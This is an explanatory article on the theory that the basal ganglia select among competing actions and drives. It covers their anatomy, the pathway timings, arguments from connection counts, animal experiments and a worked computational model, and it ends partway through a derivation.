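# Basal ganglia action selection and the arbitration of competing drives

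## The problem of competing drives and the parts of the basal ganglia

Animals often have reason to do several incompatible things at once. Students of animal behaviour call this problem behaviour switching or decision-making, and robot builders call it action selection. Much of the research on it in vertebrates concerns the basal ganglia, a group of connected clusters of neurons (nuclei) in the forebrain and midbrain. Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease both involve the loss of neurons in these nuclei or projecting to them. Humphries and Gurney (2021) recall in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* that for a long time researchers were confident only that the basal ganglia had something to do with movement. According to an influential theory from 1999, the basal ganglia select which action an animal takes.

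Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, introduced the problem with a hypothetical animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. The animal should eat when its energy reserves are low and food is near. It should switch to drinking if thirst becomes more pressing, if it is nearly full, or if it looks for food and finds none. Even a weak sign of danger should quickly interrupt feeding or drinking. Because the world changes, experience should be able to shift the balance among the three.

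Hunger, thirst and fear are drives, meaning internal states that each favour one class of behaviour without specifying the action. Command systems are brain systems that can specify an action, such as turning towards food or running from a shadow. They probably exist at every level of the nervous system from the brainstem to the cortex, and several can be active in parallel. But they all need the same motor neurons and muscles, which Redgrave and colleagues call the final common motor path, so two command systems cannot move the legs in opposite directions at the same time.

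The salience of a candidate action is how strongly it competes for control of behavior. An empty stomach raises the salience of feeding, as do the smell of food and places where the animal has eaten before. Salience therefore combines internal need, external cues and learning, and evolution presumably sets some of the weights. A faint rustle, for example, has to count for more than its loudness suggests because it could be a predator. Grooming is rarely urgent, but it must win sometimes or the animal's coat will suffer. This account assumes that the salience of actions serving different drives can be compared on a single scale, or common currency.

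### What a selection mechanism has to do

Before considering neurons, Redgrave and colleagues worked out from behaviour what a good selection mechanism would need. Other things being equal, it should select the strongest of the competing drives. An animal without this ability might keep grazing when a fox is a few metres away.

The selection mechanism should also switch cleanly, so that a competitor with only a slight edge wins quickly and completely. Otherwise, an animal slightly more thirsty than hungry would hesitate between drinking and eating. Losing competitors may remain active after the selection, but they should not distort the winner's action. If they did, a fleeing animal would swerve towards food as it passed. A winner-take-all competition, in which the strongest competitor gets full control, meets both requirements.

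Dithering is a subtler failure, because an action that is going well can cause it. Suppose an animal is slightly more hungry than thirsty. After a few mouthfuls of food it is more thirsty than hungry, so it walks to the water, where a few sips reverse the order again. It spends its day walking back and forth and gets little food or water. The remedy is persistence, also called hysteresis, a bias towards continuing the current action. A positive feedback loop can provide this by maintaining or briefly boosting support for the selected action. However, an animal with too much persistence would be slow to leave its food when a predator appeared.

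The mechanism must also end an action that has succeeded or is making no progress. Otherwise, an animal might keep digging at an empty burrow.

### The nuclei, in the order that signals pass through them

Signals enter the basal ganglia mainly through the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus. The striatum is much larger and consists of the caudate nucleus, the putamen and the ventral striatum. It receives excitatory fibres from almost the whole cerebral cortex and from parts of the thalamus (a relay structure in the middle of the brain), the amygdala and the hippocampus. Signals also reach it from some brainstem structures that can produce approach or escape on their own. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* (Coizet, Al Tannir and colleagues, 2023) traces one such route from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head towards or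 away from things, through the thalamus to the striatum.

Nearly 95% of striatal neurons are projection neurons, according to *Opioidergic Modulation of Striatal Circuits*. Their axons leave the striatum and release the transmitter GABA, which inhibits the target neurons. The two main types carry different dopamine receptors, D1 or D2, and send their axons to different places.

The subthalamic nucleus is tiny by comparison, and it is the only source of excitation within the basal ganglia. It receives input directly from the frontal and motor cortex, the thalamus and the brainstem, so a cortical signal can reach it without passing through the striatum.

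The external globus pallidus lies between the inputs and outputs of the basal ganglia. Striatal D2 neurons inhibit it and the subthalamic nucleus excites it. It inhibits the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei, and some of its fibres run back to the striatum. Humphries and Gurney note that it contains at least two populations with different inputs and targets, although older models treated it as one.

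The output nuclei are the internal globus pallidus (in rodents, the entopeduncular nucleus) and the substantia nigra pars reticulata. Their neurons inhibit movement centres in the brainstem, including the superior colliculus, and the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex. In *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, Humphries (2025) gives figures for one hemisphere of the rat brain of about 2.8 million neurons in the striatum and about 30,000 in the output nuclei together. The striatum's signals must therefore pass through a population about a hundredth of its size.

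Dopamine neurons lie somewhat outside this route, in the substantia nigra pars compacta and the neighbouring ventral tegmental area. They project to the striatum, and receive inhibition from it and excitation from the subthalamic nucleus. They fire in bursts when something unexpected and biologically important happens, such as the arrival of a reward, and their firing dips when an expected reward fails to come. Dopamine favours activity in striatal neurons with D1 receptors and discourages it in those with D2 receptors. According to *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* (Schroll and Hamker, 2013), experiments support an effect on learning, in which dopamine helps to strengthen cortical connections onto D1 neurons and weaken those onto D2 neurons. At the time of the review, it was less certain whether dopamine also excites D1 neurons and inhibits D2 neurons from moment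 to moment.

The striatum is also divided into patches called striosomes and a surrounding matrix, both of which contain D1 and D2 neurons. *Two Coordinates for Dopamine in the Basal Ganglia* (Horváth and Mirnics, 2026) cites mouse studies in which pathways from the striosomes regulate the dopamine neurons, alongside the better-known pathways that control the output nuclei.

### Constant inhibition and disinhibition

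Neurons in the output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire all the time, at about 60 spikes a second in primates and about 30 in rodents. The usual account of how these nuclei permit a movement therefore begins with active neurons, unlike most descriptions of a neural signal, which begin with a quiet neuron that starts to fire.

1. At rest, the output neurons release a steady stream of GABA onto their targets in the thalamus and brainstem. A command system may be exciting those same targets, but the inhibition keeps them from responding much.
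2. A group of striatal neurons becomes active and inhibits a particular group of output neurons.
3. Those output neurons slow down or stop, and their targets no longer receive the inhibition. Output neurons elsewhere carry on firing, so other targets stay blocked.
4. The released targets respond to the excitation from the command system, and the movement goes ahead.

Disinhibition releases a target by silencing the neurons that were inhibiting it. This allows a movement, but the excitation that drives it has to come from somewhere else. Eye movements are the standard example. Neurons in the substantia nigra pars reticulata continuously inhibit the superior colliculus. *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons* summarises primate work in which these neurons fire less during a saccade, the rapid jump of the eyes from one point to another, freeing collicular neurons to drive the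 eyes.

Output neurons can increase their firing as well as pause. Falasconi, Kanodia and Arber (2025), in *Dynamic basal ganglia output signals license and suppress forelimb movements*, recorded 646 of them in mice reaching through a slit for food pellets. About 72% fired less during at least one part of the task, and 88% fired more during at least one part, so many did both. Increased firing adds to the inhibition of a target, and the simple account of disinhibition gives these increases little role beyond holding back unwanted movements.

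### The direct, indirect and hyperdirect pathways

Cortical signals can reach the output nuclei by three main routes. Counting the inhibitory links in each gives its effect.

In the direct pathway, the cortex excites striatal D1 neurons, which inhibit the output nuclei. With only one inhibitory link, a stronger cortical signal reduces output firing and releases their target from inhibition. In the indirect pathway, striatal D2 neurons inhibit the external globus pallidus, which then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus less. These two inhibitory links cancel out, so the subthalamic nucleus becomes more active and excites the output nuclei, raising their firing. A shorter version runs straight from the external globus pallidus to the output nuclei, with the same result. In the hyperdirect pathway, the cortex bypasses the striatum and excites the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output nuclei.

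The routes also take different amounts of time. Briefly stimulating a monkey's primary motor cortex with an electric current typically makes neurons in the internal globus pallidus fire more, then less, then more again. The table gives the average delays that Schroll and Hamker report.

| Pathway | Route from the cortex | Effect on output firing | Delay after stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperdirect | Subthalamic nucleus → output nuclei | Rises | About 8 ms |
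| Direct | Striatum (D1) → output nuclei | Falls | About 21 ms |
| Indirect (long route) | Striatum (D2) → external globus pallidus → subthalamic nucleus → output nuclei | Rises | About 30 ms |

Matching each phase to a pathway was difficult because earlier researchers had blocked the subthalamic nucleus with drugs, which removed both rises and also changed how the output neurons fired at rest. Inoue, Koketsu and colleagues (2012), in *Immunotoxin-Mediated Tract Targeting in the Primate Brain*, used a more selective method. They injected a virus into the subthalamic nucleus of two macaques. The virus travelled backwards along incoming axons and caused the neurons at the other end to make a human receptor. The researchers then injected the supplementary motor area, a cortical region involved in movement, with a toxin that attacks cells with that receptor. The toxin killed the cortical neurons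 that project to the subthalamic nucleus and spared their neighbours.

Afterwards the early rise in output firing was 12% of its former size. The dip, the late rise and the resting rate of about 46 spikes a second did not change significantly. The same toxin had no such effect in a third macaque, in which the virus had missed its target. The early rise therefore comes from the hyperdirect pathway. The effect on behaviour is less clear. Inoue and colleagues saw no obvious movement problems, but they had designed the experiment to test the method and did not look closely.

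People also have a fast route of this kind. *Dopamine amplifies subthalamic long-latency responses to cortical stimulation* reports that in patients with Parkinson's disease, stimulating the motor cortex produces a response in the subthalamic nucleus after about 2.6 ms.

The pathways differ in spread as well as speed. Striatal axons reach small, well-defined areas of the output nuclei, while subthalamic axons spread widely and excite many neurons. Because the striatal projections are narrow, a small group of neurons in each nucleus can represent one candidate action. Modellers call such a group a channel. The wide subthalamic projections can affect many channels at once. Inoue and colleagues accordingly describe a sequence in which the hyperdirect pathway first holds back a broad set of movements, the direct pathway then releases the wanted one, and the indirect pathway finally suppresses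 movement again.

Coizet and colleagues apply a similar idea to an animal that is feeding when a predator attacks. Signals to the subthalamic nucleus broadly increase firing in the basal ganglia's output nuclei, which interrupts the feeding. Signals to the striatum that favor escape can then release the defensive action.

### Which drive, which action and what kind of movement

It is hard to specify what an animal selects, partly because using one part of the body does not always tie up the rest. A person can walk and chew gum at the same time, for example. Some combinations are physically possible but unwise, such as walking forwards while looking backwards, so something must also decide which lower-level selections may go together. Redgrave and colleagues therefore describe a hierarchy. At the top, the animal settles on a general course, such as getting food. This primes the actions that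 could serve it, and the chosen action in turn primes suitable patterns of muscle activity. The competition at each lower level then involves only candidates that fit the choice above it.

This raises three questions: which drive prevails, which action serves that drive, and how the animal carries out the movement. A part of the brain might help determine one of these without affecting the others. If the animal is hungry and thirsty, thirst may prevail, and the animal could then walk to the stream or lick the dew from a leaf. How it carries out the movement includes the muscles it uses, the path it takes and the movement's vigour. Vigour is the speed, size or force of a movement, as distinct from which movement the animal makes.

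The distinction matters in experiments because a single measurement can fit all three. Suppose a drug in the striatum makes a rat take longer to reach a water spout. The drug may have weakened the rat's thirst relative to its other drives. The rat may be just as thirsty but have tried another way of getting water first. Or it may have set off for the spout at once but walked more slowly. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to know how much the rat drinks when it arrives, what it does on the way and how fast it moves.

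## The case that the basal ganglia are a central selector

In 1999 Redgrave and colleagues argued that vertebrates settle conflicts between command systems with a central selector, and that the basal ganglia are that selector. A central selector is a single dedicated device that receives bids from all the competing systems and grants or denies each one control of the body. Earlier researchers had already proposed that the basal ganglia favour some movements at the expense of others. Denny-Brown and Yanagisawa had put forward a version of this idea by 1976, and in 1996 Mink described the basal ganglia as selecting one motor programme and inhibiting its competitors. Redgrave and colleagues added an argument from design. They compared several ways an animal or robot might resolve conflicts between command systems, concluded that a central selector had important advantages, and then looked for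 its features in the anatomy of the basal ganglia.

### Three ways to resolve a conflict

The simplest arrangement is a fixed order of priority. The roboticist Rodney Brooks used one in the subsumption architecture, a design for controlling mobile robots that he introduced in 1986. The controller is a stack of layers, each linking sensors to motors and producing one kind of behaviour, such as wandering or avoiding obstacles. A higher layer can block a lower layer's output and substitute its own, but not the reverse. Such a robot reacts quickly and works well when it has few goals. With more layers, the designer finds it harder to choose an order that suits every situation.

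A fixed ranking of hunger and thirst would ignore how strong each drive is. If feeding always outranked drinking, a slightly hungry animal with food in front of it would keep eating however thirsty it became. Reversing the order would cause the same problem, because a slightly thirsty animal at a stream would keep drinking even if it were starving.

Some parts of the vertebrate brain seem to work by fixed priority. Prescott, Redgrave and Gurney (1999), in *Layered control architectures in robots and vertebrates*, likened Brooks's robots to the rat's defence system, in which higher levels of the brain can suppress or adjust the reactions of lower ones. But all those levels serve defence. The order of priority among defence, feeding and reproduction changes dramatically with circumstances, as Prescott notes in *Evolution of Action Selection Mechanisms*, and fixed wiring cannot account for that.

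Mutual inhibition is more flexible. Each command system excites the muscles and inhibits every other command system. If the drinking system becomes slightly more active than the feeding system, it inhibits feeding more strongly and receives less inhibition in return, so the gap widens until the feeding system is almost inactive. This produces a winner-take-all competition without any part of the network being dedicated to selection. The inhibitory links can also differ in strength, so that escape suppresses grooming more than grooming suppresses escape.

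The brain switches between sleep and waking through mutual inhibition. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature, is active mainly during sleep. These neurons and several brainstem nuclei that are most active during waking inhibit each other, so the animal passes quickly from one state to the other. Another group of hypothalamic neurons keeps small disturbances from tipping the switch.

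With a central selector, the command systems do not need to inhibit one another. Each sends the selector a signal that reflects its salience, and the selector returns a signal that lets the winner act and holds back the rest.

### Counting the connections

The main argument for a central selector is that it needs fewer links when there are many command systems. Redgrave and colleagues took this argument from Snaith and Holland, who in 1990 compared central selection with mutual inhibition for use in animals and robots. If *n* command systems all inhibit one another, each needs a link to the *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) links. A central selector needs one link from each command system and one link back, which makes 2*n*. Adding a command system to the mutually inhibiting network takes 2*n* new links, because the new system and each existing one must inhibit each other, whereas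 adding one to the central selector always takes two.

| Competitors | Links with mutual inhibition | Links with a central selector | Extra links for one more competitor (mutual inhibition) | Extra links for one more competitor (central selector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 | 40 | 2 |

A central selector and mutual inhibition need the same number of connections when three systems compete, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a selector in an animal that can only feed, drink or escape. With only two competitors, as in the switch between sleep and waking, mutual inhibition needs fewer. A selector needs far fewer at around ten competitors, so the strength of the argument depends on how many command systems actually compete for the same muscles, which Redgrave and colleagues did not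 specify.

The count also omits the wiring that compares the bids inside the selector. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that mutual inhibition does this too, but between neighbouring groups of neurons within the basal ganglia. If ten channels all inhibited one another, they would need 90 internal links in addition to the 20 external ones. That makes 110 links, more than the 90 that the command systems would have needed without a selector.

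Channels inside a selector can compete without each being linked to every other. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* (Barron, Gurney and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard model of decision-making in which the channels share one pool of inhibitory neurons, so each needs only a link to the pool and a link back. The subthalamic nucleus, whose axons spread across many channels, could play a similar part in the basal ganglia.

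Even with dense internal wiring, a central selector would need fewer long connections. Its internal links are short because they join neighbouring groups of neurons, whereas a link between a command system in the cortex and another in the brainstem has to cross much of the brain. According to 1991 work by Ringo, cited by Prescott, large brains cannot keep distant areas as highly connected as small brains can. An arrangement with few long links should therefore cope better as brains get larger.

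A harder problem for the argument is that it assumes every command system has to inhibit every other, when two that use different muscles may not need to. Grouping the competitors reduces the number of links further. Suppose nine actions fall into three groups of three, and both the groups and the actions within each group compete by mutual inhibition. Each group needs 6 internal links and the groups need 6 between them, for a total of 24. Mutual inhibition among all nine actions would need 72 links, and a single selector would need 18. Redgrave and colleagues themselves thought the brain divides selection into levels in roughly this way, and the more it does so, the less it gains from a central selector.

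### A separate part for selection

Redgrave and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the number of competitors. Deciding when to chew is a different problem from recognising food or moving the jaw. If separate circuits handle these problems, evolution can improve the jaw movement without altering how often the animal eats.

Some small networks in invertebrates don't separate selecting a movement from producing it. The same neurons produce several patterns of movement, and a small change in their input or in the chemicals around them switches the network from one pattern to another. Nobody can identify particular neurons that do the selecting. In such a network, a mutation that improved one movement might also change when the animal makes it.

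Some animals nevertheless manage without the separation. Gribkova, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A common modular design of nervous systems originating in soft-bodied invertebrates*, describe the predatory sea slug *Pleurobranchaea californica*, which approaches the smell of food when hungry and turns away when full. The level of excitation in its feeding network represents how hungry it is, and determines both whether it approaches or avoids a smell and how strong a stimulus must be before it starts to feed. This threshold can vary a million-fold between a ravenous slug and a sated one. Once the slug is feeding, its neurons for turning and crawling are inhibited, so it does not overrun its prey before finishing the meal.

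In this slug, one network handles both drives and selection, which Gribkova and colleagues assign in vertebrates to the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia, respectively. The slug's choices are very simple, mostly whether to approach or avoid something and whether to move at all. A separate selector may be useful only to an animal that can do many more things.

The drawback of a shared selector is that damage to it could affect every kind of behaviour at once. Redgrave and colleagues accepted this consequence and used it to explain why animals that have lost most of their dopamine hardly move.

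### Why the basal ganglia fit the description

A central selector would need input from every command system, a way to compare their salience, and outputs to the places where commands reach the motor system. Few other brain structures receive signals from as many regions as the striatum does.

Redgrave and colleagues noted that many of the fibres entering the striatum are thin side branches of larger axons, whose main trunks run on to motor regions of the brainstem and spinal cord or to other parts of the forebrain. A command could therefore travel directly towards the muscles while a copy went to the basal ganglia. The overall strength of each copy might indicate the command's salience on a common scale. Disinhibition would then let the most salient command take effect while the others remained blocked. It could also feed back to strengthen the winning command system, so that its selection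 persisted.

If the basal ganglia are a central selector, dopamine would affect how easily one action interrupts another. Redgrave and colleagues concluded from drug studies that mild or moderate increases in dopamine activity tend to make animals switch behaviours more readily, and that comparable decreases may slow switching. Amphetamine increases dopamine transmission and makes striatal neurons respond more strongly to their inputs, which would make it easier for a competing action to interrupt the current one.

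The theory could also explain why researchers have linked the basal ganglia to perception, memory, attention and pain relief. The salience of an action depends on what the animal perceives, remembers and feels, so striatal neurons would respond to all these things even if the basal ganglia only selected actions. Similarly, if an injection into the striatum stops a rat from grooming, the rat may still be able to groom but no longer able to select grooming.

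This breadth makes the theory hard to test, though Redgrave and colleagues saw it as a strength. Findings that striatal neurons respond to smells, rewards or places cannot count against a theory that expects responses of every kind. They also proposed that people with Parkinson's disease have difficulty removing inhibition, that those with Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease fail to suppress unselected actions, and that those with obsessive-compulsive disorder fail to register that an action has succeeded. These proposals redescribe symptoms that doctors already knew about, so they don't test the theory well either. Better tests come from experiments in which researchers change the output of the basal ganglia and observe what the animal does.

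### A competition at each of three levels

Redgrave and colleagues also suggested where in the striatum each level of selection might take place. Anatomists divide the striatum into limbic, associative and motor regions according to their connections. The limbic region receives input from many of the brain's main motivational systems, so drives might compete there. Actions that could serve the winning drive would then compete in the associative region, and movements in the motor region. Much the same circuit could make the selection at all three levels.

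The result of one competition would have to reach the next by an indirect route. Redgrave and colleagues drew on Joel and Weiner's description of two kinds of loop between the striatum and the cortex. Some loops return to the region of the striatum where they began, and others lead to a different region. Loops that lead to a different region could carry the result from the limbic region to the associative region and then to the motor region.

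This three-level scheme was a proposal based on anatomical evidence. Redgrave and colleagues described no experiment in which drives competed in one region and actions in another. Computer simulations give some reason to think that a hierarchy is useful. In *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection*, Bryson reports that a hierarchical controller outperformed fully parallel ones in a fast-changing simulated world where the agent had many conflicting goals. But a hierarchy could be a good way to organise behaviour even if its levels don't correspond to the three regions of the striatum.

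### Rats without a cortex

In vertebrates other than mammals, the main inputs and outputs of the basal ganglia connect them with the midbrain. Redgrave and colleagues inferred that the basal ganglia may originally have settled conflicts between midbrain systems for behaviours such as orienting and escape. The expansion of the cortex in mammals would then have added new competitors to an existing selector. If so, an animal that lost its cortex should still be able to choose among its evolutionarily older behaviours.

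Research on rats largely bears this out. Rats without a cortex still mate, turn towards things and defend themselves. They also eat, drink and groom under appropriate conditions, and they can put actions together into purposeful sequences. However, Prescott notes that they lack skilled movements, do badly at various learning tasks and seem more controlled by whatever stimulus is in front of them.

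Rats therefore do not need a cortex to arbitrate between their basic drives. But the operation spares the hypothalamus and brainstem as well as the basal ganglia, so it does not show that the basal ganglia do the arbitrating. Redgrave and colleagues add that damage to the relevant parts of the basal ganglia seriously impairs the same behaviours. This is more direct evidence, but a rat that stops feeding after such damage may have lost its hunger or its ability to make the movements, rather than its ability to select feeding.

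In his lecture slides *Modelling Natural Intelligence*, Prescott lists what rats can still do after cuts at three lower levels of the brain. A rat that keeps its diencephalon (the thalamus and hypothalamus) and everything below it produces motivated sequences of behaviour. A rat with nothing above the midbrain can perform individual actions, and one with only the hindbrain can make the component movements. The striatum lies in front of the diencephalon. If the highest cut separates the two, rats can produce motivated sequences without a striatum, and the basal ganglia cannot be the only structure that organises them.

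### Rats that cannot ignore a touch

Other experiments interfered with the output of the basal ganglia. In one, researchers injected the substantia nigra of rats with muscimol, which silences the output neurons there by imitating the inhibitory transmitter GABA. In another, they injected the superior colliculus with picrotoxin, which blocks the effect of GABA on collicular neurons. Both drugs kept the colliculus free from inhibition, as though the basal ganglia had permanently selected its actions.

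The rats in both experiments turned towards anything that touched their whiskers and bit it if they could. They seemed unable to stop. Normal rats soon get used to a repeated harmless touch, but these rats kept responding. Monkeys given similar treatments made compulsive eye movements towards things they saw.

In the opposite fault, the basal ganglia cannot release their targets from inhibition, so the animal hardly moves and only particularly strong stimuli rouse it.

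These results are good evidence that inhibition from the basal ganglia can determine whether a stimulus leads to an action. The nigral injections are more specific, because picrotoxin in the colliculus also blocks GABA from neurons outside the basal ganglia. However, neither experiment shows that the basal ganglia compare the salience of different actions. Disrupting their output would have the same effect if another part of the brain made the choice and the basal ganglia only carried it out.

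The biting rats also led Redgrave and colleagues to infer that circuits outside the basal ganglia coordinate the muscles. A rat has to coordinate its head and mouth to bite a moving object. The injected rats did this without difficulty, although their basal ganglia could not have been sending the colliculus a timed series of signals. The motor region of the striatum might then select a part of the body to use, such as the mouth or a paw, rather than a detailed pattern of muscle activity.

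### The same nuclei in other animals

All vertebrates have basal ganglia. Redgrave and colleagues reported in 1999 that the main nuclei appeared to have counterparts in every vertebrate group, with largely the same transmitters and connections in at least the jawed vertebrates. Stephenson-Jones, Grillner and colleagues later extended the comparison to the lamprey, a jawless fish whose lineage split very early from those of other living vertebrates. Barron and colleagues cite this work in describing the basal ganglia as highly conserved.

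The relative size of the striatum is another clue that the basal ganglia are a central selector. The striatum takes up roughly the same share of the forebrain in all classes of vertebrate, whereas the cortex and cerebellum grew much larger as mammals evolved. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that mammals gained more numerous and more sophisticated command systems without needing a proportionally larger selector.

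A structure that has changed so little probably does something that all vertebrates need. They all need to resolve conflicts between actions, but they also need to learn from reward and adjust the speed of their movements. The anatomical similarity therefore makes selection a plausible function but does not favour it over those alternatives.

Central control of conflicting actions may be older than the vertebrates. Jellyfish coordinate feeding and swimming with little central control. Flatworms have a simple brain, and without it they still produce parts of normal swimming and crawling but never combine them into the usual sequences. Prescott discusses Koopowitz and Keenan's proposal that brains first evolved in animals with a left and a right side, to stop the two sides from doing contradictory things.

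Insects may provide a closer parallel. Barron and colleagues suggest that the lateral protocerebrum, a region of the insect brain close to the motor system, has a similar role to the basal ganglia. Signals about a smell reach it by several routes, some excitatory and some inhibitory. One route passes through the mushroom bodies, where learning changes the insect's response. Honeybees that have learned to associate a smell with sugar show less overall activity in the neurons that run from the mushroom bodies to this region. Those neurons are probably inhibitory, so the insect, like a vertebrate, would release an action by reducing inhibition.

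Strausfeld and Hirth go further and argue that the two structures may descend from a common ancestral one. Barron and colleagues treat this as a possibility, but note that the insect and vertebrate lineages have evolved separately for an estimated billion years and that any shared mechanism might have arisen by convergent evolution. They also acknowledge that the lateral protocerebrum is poorly studied and that most of the evidence concerns smell.

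### Selection outside the basal ganglia

Redgrave and colleagues assigned the basal ganglia the narrow task of arbitrating between systems that lie far apart in the brain. They thought it likely that selection of some kind occurs throughout the nervous system, much of it without a central device.

Escape in fish shows why a shared selector might not suit every decision. When a predator strikes, many fish bend sharply into a C shape and dart away. A pair of giant neurons in the brainstem, the Mauthner cells, helps produce this movement, but fish without them can still perform it almost as fast and as strongly. Eaton and colleagues, whose work Prescott describes, concluded that the cells' main function may be to suppress competing actions. Their very large axons carry signals fast enough to suppress a conflicting command before it can interfere.

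A second central selector may exist below the basal ganglia. Infant rats can switch between basic behaviours before their basal ganglia have developed, and so can animals that have lost the forebrain and much of the midbrain. Prescott thinks the most likely candidate is the medial reticular formation, a column of neurons in the core of the brainstem. It receives information from all the external and internal senses and sends signals to the neurons that control the face, the limbs and walking.

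Humphries, Gurney and Prescott proposed that clusters of neurons in this column each represent a component of a behaviour. Compatible clusters would become active together and incompatible ones would fall silent. In an adult, the basal ganglia might then release an innate behaviour as a whole, with the reticular formation assembling its parts. Their simulations showed that the column's wiring could support this, but not that the brainstem works this way.

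Redgrave and colleagues also left open what the basal ganglia select and how they could select two compatible actions at the same time. The candidates in their account range from a general course of action, such as getting food, to the use of a particular part of the body, and different regions of the striatum may deal with different ones. What counts as a single candidate may also change as the animal learns. A beginner may have to select each movement in a sequence separately, while an expert seems to select the whole sequence as a unit.

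## How the circuit could pick one action

In 1999 Redgrave and colleagues argued that the basal ganglia compare bids, but they did not work out how the nuclei could do it. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave proposed an answer in a pair of papers, *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). Their model describes the wiring of the nuclei in a few equations. It takes the salience of each action as input and calculates which actions the output nuclei would release. It does not address how an animal puts hunger and thirst on one scale.

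### Focused inhibition and diffuse excitation

Each candidate action in the model has its own channel, with one unit in every nucleus. A unit represents a group of neurons, and its activity moves gradually towards a level that depends on its current inputs. The action's salience reaches the channel's units in the striatum and the subthalamic nucleus at the same time.

Striatal inhibition is narrow and subthalamic excitation is wide, so each group of output neurons receives inhibition that depends on its own channel's bid and excitation that depends on all the bids. If one bid is strong enough compared with the rest, inhibition outweighs excitation in that channel, its output neurons fire less, and the action can go ahead.

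A simplified calculation shows the principle. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the 2001 papers.

output = 0.2 + 0.5 × (sum of all saliences) − own salience

The 0.2 is a constant background. The middle term is the excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, and the last is the inhibition from the striatum. An action goes ahead if its output is below 0.3.

| Saliences | Feeding's output | Drinking's output | Escape's output | Result |
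|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding 0.6, drinking 0.4, escape 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.65 | The animal feeds |
| The same, but escape 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.25 | The animal flees |
| As in the first row, plus six other bids of 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.25 | Nothing goes ahead |

In the second row, a predator has appeared and the animal is as hungry as before. The feeding channel's output has risen from 0.15 to 0.55 because the escape bid adds excitation to every channel. The same bid releases escape and stops feeding, so the animal needs no separate command to stop eating. Humphries and Gurney explain switching in the full model in the same way.

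### Why many weak bids do not jam the circuit

The simplified version fails in the third row. Feeding still has the strongest bid, by the same margin as before, but six weak bids for actions such as grooming and exploring have raised the excitation so much that no output falls below 0.3. An animal built this way would freeze whenever it had many options.

In the 2001 model, the external globus pallidus keeps total excitation from growing nearly as much as the number of bids, an effect called capacity scaling. When more bids arrive, the subthalamic nucleus becomes more active and excites the external globus pallidus more, which then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus more strongly in return.

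Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998) had already simulated the loop in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*. They switched on three competitors one after another, with saliences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. The circuit selected the first, did not select the weaker second, and switched to the third when it arrived. When they removed the connection from the external globus pallidus to the subthalamic nucleus, the circuit could not properly release the winners, and the arrival of the weaker second competitor raised the output of the first.

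Gurney and his co-authors divided the basal ganglia by function, whereas the traditional division into direct and indirect pathways describes the routes that signals take. They proposed a selection pathway, in which D1 neurons and the subthalamic nucleus act on the output nuclei, and a control pathway, in which D2 neurons and the subthalamic nucleus act on the external globus pallidus. The control pathway keeps the selection pathway working as the number and strength of the bids change, but does not choose an action itself.

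### The equations

Nengo, a software library for simulating networks of neurons, includes a later version of the model and credits its constants to the 2001 work. By default it builds each unit from 100 simulated neurons. If smooth averages replace those neurons and all activity is allowed to settle, the code reduces to six equations:

- D1ᵢ = [(1 + λ)sᵢ − 0.2]₊
- D2ᵢ = [(1 − λ)sᵢ − 0.2]₊
- STNᵢ = [sᵢ − GPeᵢ + 0.25]₊
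- GPeᵢ = [E − D2ᵢ + 0.2]₊
- OUTᵢ = [E − D1ᵢ − 0.3 GPeᵢ + 0.2]₊
- E = 0.9 × (sum of STN over all channels)

The subscript *i* marks the channel, and sᵢ is the salience of its action. D1ᵢ and D2ᵢ are the activities of the channel's two striatal groups, and STNᵢ, GPeᵢ and OUTᵢ are the activities of its subthalamic, external globus pallidus and output groups. E is the excitation that the subthalamic nucleus sends to every channel. λ is the dopamine level, here 0.2. The brackets with a plus sign set negative results to zero, because neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. All quantities are in arbitrary units.

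The constants added in the third, fourth and fifth equations keep those nuclei active even when there are no bids. The 0.2 subtracted in the striatum keeps its neurons silent until a bid is strong enough. Real striatal neurons behave somewhat like this. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2006) points out that most of them are in an inactive state at any given moment and need a lot of simultaneous input to leave it, which could screen out weak bids.

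With the saliences from the first example, E settles at 0.48 and the nuclei at the following levels.

| | Feeding | Drinking | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Striatum, D1 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Striatum, D2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Subthalamic nucleus | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 |
| External globus pallidus | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Output | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

Without any bids, all three outputs would be about 0.17. Feeding's output has fallen below that level and the other two have risen above it, so inhibition eases only for feeding. If the bid for escape rises to 0.9, the outputs become 0.24 for feeding, 0.44 for drinking and 0 for escape, and the animal flees.

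Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, use the resting level to measure how fully the circuit releases an action:

release = 1 − (output ÷ resting output)

They treat results below 0 as 0, and count an action as fully selected at 0.95 or more. Their resting output is 0.169, which the six equations also give for five channels. By this measure, escape at an input of 0.9 is fully selected, but feeding at an input of 0.6 is only about 75% released.

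The equations also show why capacity scaling works. Substituting the fourth into the third gives STNᵢ = sᵢ + D2ᵢ + 0.05 − E for any channel whose subthalamic group is active. Suppose there are *k* such channels and A is the sum of sᵢ + D2ᵢ + 0.05 across them. Then E = 0.9(A − *k*E), and therefore

E = 0.9A ÷ (1 + 0.9*k*)

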